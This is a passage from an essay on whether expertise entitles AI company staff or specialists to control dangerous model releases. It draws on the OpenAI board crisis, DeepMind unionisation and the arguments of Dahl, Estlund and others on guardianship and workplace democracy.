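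Critics of codetermination had predicted that owners would invest less if workers had more power. Jäger and colleagues found instead that companies with worker directors built up more capital. These companies also outsourced less work, and there was no clear effect on profitability. If worker directors understood complex business as poorly as the expertise objection suggests, one might expect their companies to have done worse on these measures.

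But worker directors with a third of the seats cannot outvote the shareholders' side, so the study cannot show how a company would fare under worker control. It also measured investment, wages and profits rather than product safety, and a board that makes sensible decisions about buying machinery can still misjudge a cyberattack evaluation.

Neither study could have detected an effect on rare disasters. Suppose worker directors halve the chance of disaster with each release of an AI system, from 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent. If a group of companies with worker directors and a group without them each made 100 releases, with independent risks, there would be a 47 percent chance that neither group had a disaster. Researchers would need thousands of releases to tell the two groups apart with any confidence, and they would have the same difficulty if worker directors doubled the risk.

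Coal mines have accidents every year, so Morantz could count them. For AI, researchers could study events that are more frequent than accidents, such as warnings from testers, and check whether boards with worker directors act on them sooner. That would be useful, but boards that handle ordinary warnings well may not do as well with a danger that nobody has seen before.

### Ignorance and interest

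People can misjudge a risk because they do not understand it or because they would rather not believe in it. The expertise objection is about the first problem. Highly skilled staff can still have an interest in taking a risk, and the best-known case of AI workers using their collective power raises this worry.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board controlled a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and its members had no duty to maximise profit. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened in a signed letter to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Altman returned less than a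 week after his dismissal, and three of those four directors left the board.

Many of the employees had a stake in OpenAI's profits. The company had been arranging for them to sell some of their holdings at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. So the people who knew most about OpenAI's models also had a strong financial reason to want the old leadership back.

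The employees who signed may have had reasons other than money. The board had explained very little, and many employees trusted Altman or feared that the company would collapse. Some may have signed because everyone around them was signing. They also lacked important information, because they had not seen what Altman told the directors, and skill in machine learning could not substitute for it.

It is also unclear how far the dispute was about safety. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded in 2024 that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. It is therefore hard to infer from the episode how OpenAI's staff would vote on a dangerous release. It is still good evidence that a workforce can side with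 its chief executive against the directors who supervise him, and a chamber of workers like the one Ferreras proposes might have done the same.

In spring 2026, London staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began a campaign for union recognition after Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its models on classified networks. According to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, the staff wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists their other demands, including a renewed promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, an independent ethics body and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds.

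Only members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) had voted on unionising DeepMind, and 98 percent of them backed the bid, though some headlines said that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise. In May, DeepMind refused to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The wider staff had not voted by December 1, though Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, expected the election soon.

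Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. Nolan said around 1,000 in May, Computer Weekly wrote "at least 1,000" and the CWU "over 1,000". Steinhorn's report, the most recent, gives 1,200. A separate union, Prospect, is recruiting across Google's British workforce of more than 7,000. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed in November to let Prospect into its offices, and that Prospect hopes to win a say over pay, flexible working and how the company introduces AI.

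Campaigners at DeepMind are asking the company to give up business, and one of them, research engineer Sofia Liguori, resigned in October over its military contracts. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that her concern was those existing contracts, not a speculative AI apocalypse. Liguori also made public a clause in DeepMind's contracts that forbade researchers to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Steinhorn says the company is now looking to amend the clause.

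The workforces at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were both highly skilled, so a difference in expertise is unlikely to explain why they pushed in opposite directions. Money may be part of the explanation. A single military contract makes little difference to the value of a Google employee's shares, while OpenAI's staff stood to lose much of what they had if the company fell apart. But the two groups faced different choices, and DeepMind's union members, who had chosen to join a campaign, may not be typical of their colleagues.

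The campaign is also mainly about who should use the technology, which is largely a moral question, so it provides little evidence of how well DeepMind's staff would judge test results or estimate the chance of a disaster. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the staff might seek a seat in ethics reviews, in deployment decisions or even on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Any of these would bring them much closer to safety-critical decisions.

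Union recognition alone might not give workers a formal say over safety decisions. Google described the request from DeepMind's UK staff that it turned down in May as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). It now argues that the law limits negotiations to such matters and excludes the choice of contracts and technologies, Steinhorn reports. If that view prevails, a recognised union would have no formal say over a release. Its members could still threaten to leave or strike, and the company would find them hard to replace. That would give them something like a veto, but no procedure for hearing evidence about the risk.

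A conflict of interest needs a different remedy from a lack of knowledge. More training would have done little for OpenAI's staff, who already understood the technology. A company could bar worker directors from owning its shares, much as El-Sayed's plan bars public directors from returning to jobs at major technology companies. But the employees who elect those directors would still own shares, and they could vote for whoever promised to protect the shares' value.

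## Whether greater knowledge gives a right to rule

Suppose the testers in the release case know best. They understand the model, have estimated the danger accurately, and have thought harder than anyone else about what hospitals would gain. Everyone else would be wise to listen to them. But the expertise objection justifies leaving safety-critical decisions with experts only if their knowledge also gives them a right to decide for people who disagree.

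Plato thought knowledge could give a right to rule. In the *Republic*, he compares democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none has learned to navigate. He would hand the city to guardians who have been educated for decades in what is good for it, and the citizens could neither choose nor dismiss them. Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, finds similar ideas in Confucius and in Lenin's doctrine that the party should lead because it understands the laws of history. Dahl doesn't think the brutal regimes that have claimed to be guardians refute the idea, since democratic ideas would also look poor if judged by their abuses.

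*Las armas nucleares*, a lecture Dahl gave in Chile in March 1985, during military rule, condenses his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. He chose nuclear weapons because they are the strongest case for guardianship, as few policies are so complex and none could kill so many people. He argues that true guardians would need moral understanding of what the public good is, instrumental knowledge of how to achieve it, and virtue, meaning the ability and the will to pursue that good.

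### Moral questions for nuclear planners

Dahl takes most of his moral questions from a letter that America's Catholic bishops published in 1983. He first asks whether fighting a nuclear war could ever be right. The bishops could not imagine any situation in which it would be right to start one deliberately.

It is harder to say whether a country may threaten such a war to prevent it. Deterrence works only if the enemy believes the threat, so it involves some risk of the war that nobody should fight. Some opponents think no such risk is acceptable and would give up the weapons unilaterally. Defenders answer that this would make war more likely or mean submitting to the Soviet Union.

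Another question is when, if ever, to use the weapons. If Soviet missiles had already destroyed American cities, firing back would kill millions of people who had no part in the attack, perhaps only for revenge. Choosing targets raises a similar problem. In a 1962 German war game, the players aimed only at military targets, but the simulated strikes still killed 10 to 15 million people.

Dahl's last question is when it would be right to surrender. A researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American defence institute, tried to study the subject and found it taboo. Paul Bracken, an expert on the control of nuclear forces, knew of no study of how to end a war in Europe.

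Moral questions about nuclear weapons depend partly on facts. Whether a country may use them first, for example, depends partly on how likely a small nuclear war is to become an unlimited one. But facts about missiles can't settle how many foreign civilians a government may kill to protect its own. Dahl sees no reason to think that the few people who make nuclear policy are especially good at such moral judgements. He suspects their work may even weaken their moral sense, though he has little evidence for this beyond Bracken's impressions of the profession.

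In *Демократия и содержательная справедливость*, Shaveko (2024) criticizes Dahl and replies that moral experts probably exist. People who have spent years studying ethics are likely to reason about it more carefully than others. But Shaveko adds that their expertise would not entitle them to impose their views on anyone.

### Expert mistakes

Dahl argues that technical specialists have three further weaknesses as rulers. They know one subject well and are necessarily ignorant of most others. No single science combines the moral and technical knowledge that policy requires. Anyone could confirm this by asking a person said to have mastered such a science for policies in a dozen fields, then showing the answers to experts in each. Specialists' advice also often depends on assumptions about how the world works that no science has tested. Ordinary people tend to believe Murphy's law, that whatever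 can go wrong probably will, but planners often forget it. Dahl thinks experience supports it well, although it is not a scientific law either.

His main example is the American decision to put several nuclear warheads, each with its own target, on one missile. Relying largely on common sense, critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, which made arms control harder, and by 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single-warhead missiles.

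In 1982, for example, the warning centre of the command that defends North America against air and missile attack still had no reliable emergency power supply. Another example is the "Football", a locked case that is supposed to let the president order a nuclear strike at any moment. The official in charge of it from Lyndon Johnson's presidency to Jimmy Carter's later wrote that no president in that time could open it.

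Dahl chose these cases because they went wrong, and he doesn't count the decisions that experts got right. A second engineer would have been more likely than a citizen to notice the missing power supply. The warheads are better evidence for his argument, because the mistake was about how a rival government would behave, and knowing how to build a missile is little help in predicting that. AI developers have to make the same kind of prediction about how criminals and competitors will respond to a release.

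### Choosing between risks

Plato's guardians were supposed to have near-certain knowledge. Dahl's most original objection is that policy almost always involves choosing between risks, where such knowledge is unavailable and experts may be no more consistent than anyone else. He illustrates this with a problem devised by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

Psychologists asked people to imagine that an unusual disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Each saves 200 on average, and most people chose the first. The psychologists then described the same programmes by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people die. Under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 do. Most people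 then chose the second, although only the wording had changed. Dahl reports that sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

In the release case, directors might likewise feel differently about safeguards that "stop nine attempts in ten" and safeguards that "let one attempt in ten through". The experiment gives no reason to think the testers would be immune. But it tested individuals' choices, and a safety team with time to write out both descriptions would probably notice that they are equivalent. The result counts equally against lay people. It weakens the claim that experts have a special power of rational choice, but doesn't show that their decisions are no better overall.

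Dahl adds that real decisions are harder than the disease problem because nobody knows the probabilities. He imagines one strategy that has a good chance of avoiding nuclear war forever, but if war came, it would kill almost every American. Another strategy makes war much more likely, but the war would kill only about a quarter of them.

Some invented figures show the difficulty. If the chance of war is 10 percent under the first strategy and 50 percent under the second, the average losses are about 10 percent and 12.5 percent of the population, respectively. Someone could still prefer the second strategy because it rules out the end of the country. And if the chance of war under the first were really 15 percent, the second would have the lower average loss. Dahl concludes that such a choice has no expert answer. That seems right about the choice as a whole, though an expert who could narrow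 the range of probabilities would still help greatly.

### Delegated and alienated authority

Even guardians who knew everything might use their power for themselves, so they must also be virtuous. Dahl distinguishes between delegating authority, which people can later take back, and alienating it, which is permanent. If people alienate their authority and their rulers turn out badly, their only remedy is revolution. Officials can abuse delegated authority too, but guardianship requires people to give up their authority permanently.

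Dahl thinks experience has confirmed Lord Acton's saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and John Stuart Mill's view that people are safe from others only so far as they can protect themselves. He also points to twentieth-century authoritarian governments, whose rulers made foolish decisions partly because frightened subordinates gave them false information. None of these governments found a satisfactory way to select and train guardians, or to remove the ones who failed.

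People can also lose control without any change in the law. In a passage from his book quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, Dahl argues that if most citizens do not know enough "to understand the terms on which we can safely delegate authority", they have in practice given up that authority, and the outward forms of democracy conceal "a de facto regime of guardianship". He believed this had already happened with nuclear weapons. Schaefer (1986) wrote in a review of the book, *Dahl, Robert. Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, that crediting specialists with superior moral judgement turns citizens into "political children".

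Dahl had already raised this worry in a 1953 essay, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016). He called atomic energy one of a growing class of problems for which the usual democratic processes are "rather unsuitable". The worry persists in Van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, which concludes that no theory of nuclear strategy makes nuclear weapons policy sufficiently compatible with democracy.

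Control over advanced AI does not fit neatly into either of Dahl's categories. No electorate handed release decisions to AI companies, so the companies do not hold delegated authority. But a legislature could take those decisions away from them, so the public has not permanently lost legal control. Whether it has lost control in practice depends on what outsiders can find out. If only the developer has seen the test results in the release case, a legislator cannot know that it is time to intervene.

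The power to dismiss decision-makers is a weak safeguard against irreversible decisions unless someone can also stop those decisions beforehand. Voters who dislike a tax can elect a government that repeals it, but if a developer lets people download a dangerous model, replacing the directors the following month will not bring the copies back.

### Commercial interests and the test of virtue

Plato saw the problem of self-interest and forbade his guardians to own private property beyond what they needed to live. The people who run AI companies are in almost the opposite position, and they were not chosen through any process designed to find trustworthy rulers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading these companies and said that power became concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

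Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that its risk warnings ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. This frankness is weak evidence of good faith, because companies also list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

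Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and the company will need to sell a great deal of AI to pay for that. He describes the core of its business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also concludes that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it played down how much it would sacrifice for safety. Mowshowitz is a critic, and another reader might judge the filing's tone differently. But financial commitments this large give any executive a reason to hope that the next model is safe enough to sell.

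Commercial pressure can influence even an honest executive. When a test result is unclear, the executive may sincerely prefer the reading that lets the company meet its obligations. An executive who would gladly pause if everyone did may also keep going, because a company that pauses alone could lose its customers to a less careful rival.

Companies sometimes put safety first. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's standard, and a firm that cared only about the next quarter's sales might have released it. A serious accident would also damage a developer's business, so profit and safety often favour the same choice. A developer's virtue is tested most when the two conflict, and outsiders rarely learn how it behaved in those cases. A few good decisions therefore justify trusting a developer somewhat more, but they do not make supervision unnecessary.

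Outsiders would also struggle to replace Anthropic's leaders. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders will largely run the company through a special share. With the employees' support, they can also overrule the trust that appoints some of the company's directors. Amodei told CBS News that he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few people at a few companies were making these decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that when the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He added that this was one reason he had always favoured regulation.

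Officials may fail the test too. A minister might want a dangerous model released before an election, or before a foreign rival has one. Dahl emphasizes the ability to remove people from power because it gives citizens some protection even when they have misjudged someone's character.

### "What makes you boss?"

Dahl's case depends heavily on guardians' ignorance and selfishness. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) argues that even knowledgeable and honest experts would not have a right to rule simply because they know best. Plato's argument gets much of its appeal from the comparison with medicine, where nobody would settle a diagnosis by a vote. But Estlund points out that a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. A surgeon has no right to operate on an unwilling adult, however skilled the surgeon or helpful the operation.

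Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by giving commands. He grants that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people know the answers better than others, but he denies it follows that those people should be in charge. He replies to anyone who makes this inference, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and calls the mistake the "expert/boss fallacy".

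The step from expertise to authority would be valid if whoever knows best were always entitled to make and enforce the law. Estlund considers this principle in an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan (Cato Unbound, 2006). Under this principle, whether Catholics may rule everyone else would depend only on whether Catholicism is true. If Catholics were powerful enough, they could answer that question for themselves and start giving orders. Estlund thinks the argument is no better for economists, and it would be no better for AI safety researchers.

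He proposes instead that nobody has authority over other people without a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept. Some views do not qualify, so someone who believes their own race should rule cannot block a justification by rejecting it. But a mistaken view can still qualify, so even if the pope knows God's will, a government may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

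Estlund doubts that any claim that one group is politically wiser than everyone else could meet this requirement. Educated people may know more about politics, for example, but they also tend to be richer, which might bias them. A researcher can correct for wealth and other known differences, but a reasonable person may still suspect differences that nobody has noticed.

People have understandable reasons to suspect that the staff of AI companies are biased. Those who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build seldom apply for jobs building it, so the staff may be more optimistic than equally well-informed outsiders. Others join because they are worried and want to make the technology safer, which could bias the staff the other way. An outsider, such as a hospital patient, can doubt that company staff should have the last word without knowing which effect is larger.

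Caplan replies in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people around too, for instance when they vote for a tariff that consumers have to pay. He argues that if it is arrogant to give orders because you know better, it is surely more arrogant to give them when you don't. Estlund answers in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that bosses can be legitimate, but that "because I know best" is not what makes them so.

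Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* that a procedure's right to rule depends partly on its tendency to produce good decisions. If laws were chosen by coin toss, everyone would be equally unable to influence them, but hardly anyone would feel bound by them. A jury's verdict can bind people even when it is wrong, partly because trials are fairly good at finding out who is guilty. On this view, democracy can have authority even if experts would decide more accurately, as long as it does better than a random choice and is the most accurate of the procedures acceptable to all qualified points of view.

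This standard is demanding for lay representatives too. A board whose judgments of cyberattack evaluations were no more accurate than chance would fail it, even if its members had been chosen fairly.

Estlund is writing about governments. A developer that sells a model does not give the patients orders, so his argument applies to the release case only by analogy. The developer may be correct that the benefits justify the risk and still have no right to take that risk on the patients' behalf.

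### Where Estlund's argument runs out

In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) argues that Estlund's requirement excludes much less than Estlund intends. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a country where almost everyone is a Nazi. Estlund says Nazi views do not qualify, so the majority's objections would not prevent the few decent citizens from ruling. Estlund's requirement therefore permits rule by the wise in at least some circumstances, and he needs to explain more fully which views qualify.

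Lippert-Rasmussen also argues against the objection that educated people may have some bias nobody has noticed. The whole electorate may have one too, and since a country has to distribute votes somehow, it makes little sense to reject one system for a defect that might equally affect the alternative. The same objection would even count against denying children the vote, since adults may have hidden biases about what is good for children.

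This is a strong reply to vague suspicion, but it is weaker when the bias is known and affects one group much more than the other. For example, an executive's shares are a known source of bias, and most patients own nothing comparable.

Reasonable people may also find it easier to accept a claim to authority over a single subject. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that judges might have more say over criminal justice and teachers more say over schools. A patient could reasonably deny that computer scientists are wiser about politics in general, but would find it much harder to deny that AISI's specialists are better at telling whether a model has broken into a network.

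Lippert-Rasmussen nevertheless agrees that knowledge does not automatically bring authority, and offers another reason. The available options can depend on who decides, because people may cooperate with a decision they helped make but resist the same decision if it is imposed on them. Experts who choose the best of a poor set of options can therefore get a worse result than less knowledgeable people who choose the second best of a good set.

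In the release case, the safest plan might be to sell the model only to hospitals and have them use it to repair their software. If hospitals distrust the developer and delay the repairs, the plan will fail even if the company's experts are perfect. A less expert body that included hospital representatives might persuade hospitals to cooperate, and so get a better result despite some technical mistakes. Whether this would happen is a question of fact. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that if people would cooperate equally well with either body, this argument gives no reason to prefer the less expert one.

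Estlund later took the challenge further in a draft paper, *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019), which compares rule by the wise to the way adults overrule children. Adults may interfere when a child is not competent enough to decide and interference would prevent serious mistakes. The adult's greater competence alone does not justify interfering, because by that standard the most competent person in any group could take charge of everyone else's life.

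Democracy gives citizens equal power over one another. Estlund considers whether people have a right to this equality, and whether that right could have a limit. If some unequal arrangement produced far better and more just decisions, a defender of democracy would have to explain why equality was worth the loss. People also have a weaker claim to make their own mistakes in politics than in private life, because a voter's mistakes affect others. Estlund says his own theory faces this difficulty, which he thinks democrats have to answer but does not consider fatal.

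Bad decisions about advanced AI could cause enormous losses. If leaving release decisions to experts cut the chance of a catastrophe from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand per release, it would be hard to tell the people who might die that equal political power was worth the added risk. But nobody has shown that experts have anything like this advantage. They are far better than lay people at measuring what a model can do in tests, but no group has a record that proves it can judge the risk of rare disasters.

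### True guardians and real democracies

A defender of guardianship can object that Dahl criticises the wrong people. The officials who approved the missiles with several warheads were not guardians in Plato's sense, since they had not been trained in ethics or chosen for their virtue. Their mistakes might only show that better guardians are needed. Dahl anticipates this and replies that such people are unlikely to be available. Anyone devoted to the search for truth will not want to spend a lifetime in politics, and rulers seldom welcome its findings. Jason Brennan, a critic of universal suffrage, agrees. In *Return of the Philosopher King*, published by Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he writes that rule by philosopher-kings would be better than democracy, but that there are none, and that an office with so much power would attract people who would abuse it.

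Shaveko is more hopeful about finding competent rulers. Physicists can tell who is a good physicist without a public vote, and patients choose among doctors whom the profession has already approved. Shaveko accepts that rulers need supervision, but not that the public must therefore supply it, because different parts of an elite could check one another. The public may lack virtue too. In one example, the residents of a block of flats vote to make their ground-floor neighbour pay for repairs to the lift, which is unfair even though nearly everyone benefits.

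Professional approval works best where colleagues can see the results, as they can when a doctor's patients keep getting worse, but nobody can yet judge AI safety researchers by the catastrophes they have prevented. Elites that check one another would be better than a single company judging itself, and outside testers already find weaknesses that developers miss. But if the testers, regulators and executives all hope to work for the same few companies, they may share an interest in letting a profitable release go ahead. A small group of experts could also agree, as easily as the residents in the vote, on a plan that puts the burden on someone outside the group.

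Another objection is that Dahl compares actual guardians with an idealised democracy. This is a common fault, and *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) notes that arguments for democracy always compare it with alternatives but are usually vague about them. Dahl does try to compare like with like. He argues that democracies at their worst are a misfortune for their people, while authoritarian governments at their worst are abominable. He also argues that democracy at its best is preferable to guardianship at its best, because it lets everyone take part in making the laws, a freedom that guardianship reserves for a few.

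However, the worst guardians he has in mind controlled entire countries. Leaving AI releases to specialists would give them power over one subject in a country that still had elections, courts and a free press, so the crimes of totalitarian governments are poor evidence of how those specialists would behave.

Dahl's nuclear examples also come from a democracy. The officials who made those mistakes worked for elected presidents, and he accepts that they were under some political control. He can reply that the control was mostly nominal, but then the examples show that a democracy failed to supervise its experts and offer little evidence about how well an informed public would have decided.

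His comparison of worst cases is also less useful for the most extreme dangers of AI. Choosing the system with the least bad worst case makes sense if bad guardians can do more damage than bad voters. If either could allow the release of an AI system that killed everyone, their worst cases are the same, and the choice has to depend on how likely each is to make that mistake.

Dahl's final argument is that people learn from governing themselves, including from their mistakes, and that guardianship would stunt their moral growth. This is persuasive for schools or taxes, where people have time to do better after a bad decision, but least persuasive for nuclear war, the case he chose, because a mistake might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

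### Deferring to experts without obeying them

If all the testers reported that the safeguards did not work, a director who voted for a general release on a hunch would be reckless, whether the director represented shareholders, workers or the public. On a question like this, the specialists' knowledge is a strong reason to accept what they say. There is less reason to defer to them about how criminals will behave, and even less about how much danger the patients should have to accept.

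Someone who defers to an expert can stop deferring. A patient who usually follows a doctor's advice may still ask for a second opinion, or change doctors after a string of bad results. A board can likewise accept its testers' findings nearly every time while keeping the power to question or replace the testers.

Experts' greater knowledge does not by itself justify giving them power that nobody can take back, because a body that answers to the public could hire the same experts and follow the same advice. A defender of unaccountable power must show that accountability would make decisions worse, perhaps because frightened voters or impatient shareholders would push the body to ignore good advice. The defender must also show that this danger is greater than the danger of experts whom nobody can remove.

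## Whether the case against guardianship carries over from states to firms

Dahl and Estlund argue against guardianship, or rule by experts, in a country. An AI developer has no police force, collects no taxes and employs only people who applied for a job, so someone could reject guardianship in politics and still want experts to run the company. Defenders of workplace democracy answer with the parallel-case argument. In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), Dahl wrote that if democracy is justified in the state, "then it must also be justified in governing economic enterprises". He added that denying that democracy is justified in firms implies denying that it is justified in states. González-Ricoy points out that the second claim only restates the first.

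### From workers to citizens

The expertise objection starts from the premise that people who lack the expertise to govern a complex institution should not govern it. González-Ricoy applies the same premise to the state:

1. States are also complex institutions, and not all citizens have the expertise to govern them sufficiently well.
2. If the premise is true, not all citizens should share in governing the state.
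3. Most people reject that conclusion, so they must also reject the premise. Expertise is then not a necessary condition for governing a complex institution.

The only other ways to resist the parallel-case argument are to find a relevant difference between firms and states or to accept that neither workers nor all citizens should govern. In 1795 the French politician Boissy d'Anglas defended limits on the right to vote on the grounds that "we must be governed by the best", meaning the more educated. Jason Brennan would also restrict the vote today. Their position is consistent, and the argument gives them no reason to change it, because it assumes that democracy is justified in the state. It is aimed at the much larger group who would be embarrassed to say "let the monkeys run the zoo" about voters, as one executive did about workers.

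Even for that group, the argument leaves room to give competence some weight. Someone can think that all citizens should have a vote, even though many of them lack relevant knowledge, because political equality matters more than slightly better laws. That person does not treat expertise as a strict requirement but can still think that competence matters more when mistakes are worse.

Dahl's own reply, as Mayer reports it, is that employees almost always know more about the business they work for than citizens know about public affairs, so a standard of competence that excludes employees would exclude citizens even more easily. Employees only have to be able to tell which matters need a binding decision and to set the terms on which they delegate the others. The comparison seems right for AI developers, where a sales representative probably knows more about the company's models than the average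 voter knows about interest rates or missile defence.

Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras also deny that the need for expertise undermines the comparison between firms and states. In *Little Republics*, González-Ricoy (2021) calls their 2016 article, *In Defense of Workplace Democracy*, the most complete study of that comparison. Landemore and Ferreras examine six objections to it, including the objection that workers lack expertise, and reject all six. The expertise objection succeeds only if governing a firm takes more expertise than governing a state. This is hard to believe, since a government has to manage epidemics, wars and public finances, and regulate the industries the firms are in.

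Safety-critical decisions do not obviously weaken the case against guardianship. Decisions about nuclear weapons also have high stakes and could harm outsiders, yet elected politicians with no training in physics have the final say over them. Dahl worried that this control was mostly nominal, but very few people conclude that physicists should have it instead. Anyone who argues that releasing an AI model is too dangerous a decision for lay people to control has to explain why they may control nuclear weapons.

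### What the comparison needs

González-Ricoy reconstructs the general argument from two premises: firms resemble states in certain features, and each of those features is enough to justify democracy in states. It follows that these features also justify democracy in firms, unless some difference between firms and states cancels them out.

Firms, like states, make decisions that deeply affect the people inside them. González-Ricoy notes that the European Union had 2.5 fatal accidents at work per 100,000 employed people in 2008, not far below its rate of 3.5 intentional homicides per 100,000 inhabitants in 2011. Managers also have power over employees, as governments do over citizens, because no employment contract can foresee everything, which leaves managers free to decide much of what employees will do. A developer could hire an engineer to make a model better at programming and, a month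 later, tell the engineer to loosen the model's safeguards.

Some economists deny that employers have power over their employees. In a passage González-Ricoy quotes, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz compare telling an employee to type a letter with telling a grocer to sell you a particular brand of tuna. The employee can "fire" the boss by leaving, just as the customer can go to another shop. But most employees have only one job, so losing it hurts them far more than losing one of many customers hurts a grocer.

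The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra accepts that managers may have power much like that of officials, but thinks economic justice, rather than this similarity, should decide how to organise a firm. González-Ricoy replies that several values can matter at once, and that the parallel between states and firms could also rest on how deeply firms affect people's lives. López-Guerra's standard would in any case be little help with safety, because a developer could divide its income fairly and still release a model that shuts down hospitals.

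### Leaving a job and leaving a country

The philosopher Richard Arneson considers voluntariness the most significant difference between firms and states. Workers who dislike a company's decisions can take another job, while few citizens can easily move to another country. Jan Narveson, a libertarian philosopher, adds that a firm cannot send "men with guns" to imprison an employee who disobeys. Both argue that people who join and stay at a firm by choice have no right to a vote.

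Arneson applies the idea to states too. He imagines two neighbouring countries with a common culture, one a democracy and the other an autocracy. He thinks that if people can easily move between them, those who stay in the autocracy have much less reason to complain. Mayer finds this hard to accept, because it would also take away most Americans' right to vote in local elections, since moving to the next town is often easier than changing jobs.

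González-Ricoy regards the difference between leaving a job and leaving a country as one of degree. People who leave a job may face unemployment, lose colleagues, and find that some of their skills are useless elsewhere. Even a worker who could change jobs without these losses would not be staying by free choice if every other available job were just as humiliating. He concedes that leaving a country is usually harder, which makes the case for democracy in firms weaker than the case for democracy in states.

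People affected by an AI developer's decisions differ greatly in how easily they can leave or opt out. OpenAI's staff could threaten to move to Microsoft within days, which gave them more power than most voters ever have. A data worker at an outsourcing firm in a poor country may have no comparable alternative, and hospital patients cannot opt out at all. González-Ricoy and Magaña report in *The Demos of the Democratic Firm* that Dahl himself thought workplace democracy more useful to unskilled workers than to highly skilled and mobile ones. So if the claim to a vote depends on how hard it is to leave, the people best able to judge a model's risks may have the weakest claim.

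Mayer's version of the objection is about joining rather than leaving. A state imposes its laws on everyone who lives in its territory without asking them, and he thinks it owes them an equal vote in return. A firm, by contrast, has to recruit people. Someone who enters a monastery knowing that the monks do not elect their superior suffers no injustice, and Mayer thinks the same is true of someone who takes a job knowing that the staff do not elect the managers. But a union that automatically enrols everyone in a workplace does owe its members a vote.

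Mayer accepts that poor workers may have no real choice about whom to work for. He says society should then give them better choices, for instance through a generous welfare state or wider ownership of property. It might also guarantee a minimum voice at work that nobody can sign away. But he thinks an equal vote goes far beyond a minimum, much as guaranteeing every worker the chief executive's pay would.

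Dahl (2001), in *A Right to Workplace Democracy?*, replied that his argument was "more consequentialist" than Mayer had understood, meaning that it depended more on the effects of workplace democracy. According to Mayer's *A Rejoinder to Robert Dahl* (2001), Dahl also objected that most workers have too little bargaining power for their consent to mean much. Mayer answered that he had granted this and gone further than Dahl, and suggested that supporters of workplace democracy look for an argument that does not need the parallel between states and firms.

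Dahl and Mayer disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Mayer is sympathetic to the benefits Dahl hoped for, and thinks voters may require workplace democracy by law if those benefits convince them. But he denies that workers have a moral right to it regardless of what voters think. This disagreement matters less for safety-critical decisions than for ordinary working life, because the main question about those decisions is which arrangement would protect people best.

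Mayer's reasoning also implies that the patients in the release case have a better claim to a say than the engineers, though he does not discuss this. He thinks citizens deserve a vote because the state imposes its rules on them without asking. The engineers chose to join the developer, but nobody asked the patients whether they would accept the danger. Applying his argument this way does stretch it, because it is about having to obey rules rather than being exposed to a risk.

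### Narrow goals

One reason not to model firms on states, according to the business ethicists Robert Phillips and Joshua Margolis, is that a company can decide to do nothing but print Bibles, while a state cannot limit itself in this way because its citizens have many different aims and cannot easily go elsewhere. When the members of an organisation agree on its goal, they have less need of a vote to settle what it should do.

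González-Ricoy replies that the contrast between firms and states is exaggerated. Many people now expect companies to pursue social goals as well as profit, while states have some fixed purposes, such as protecting human rights. And employees who disagree with a company's goal are not simply free to quit if doing so would make them much worse off.

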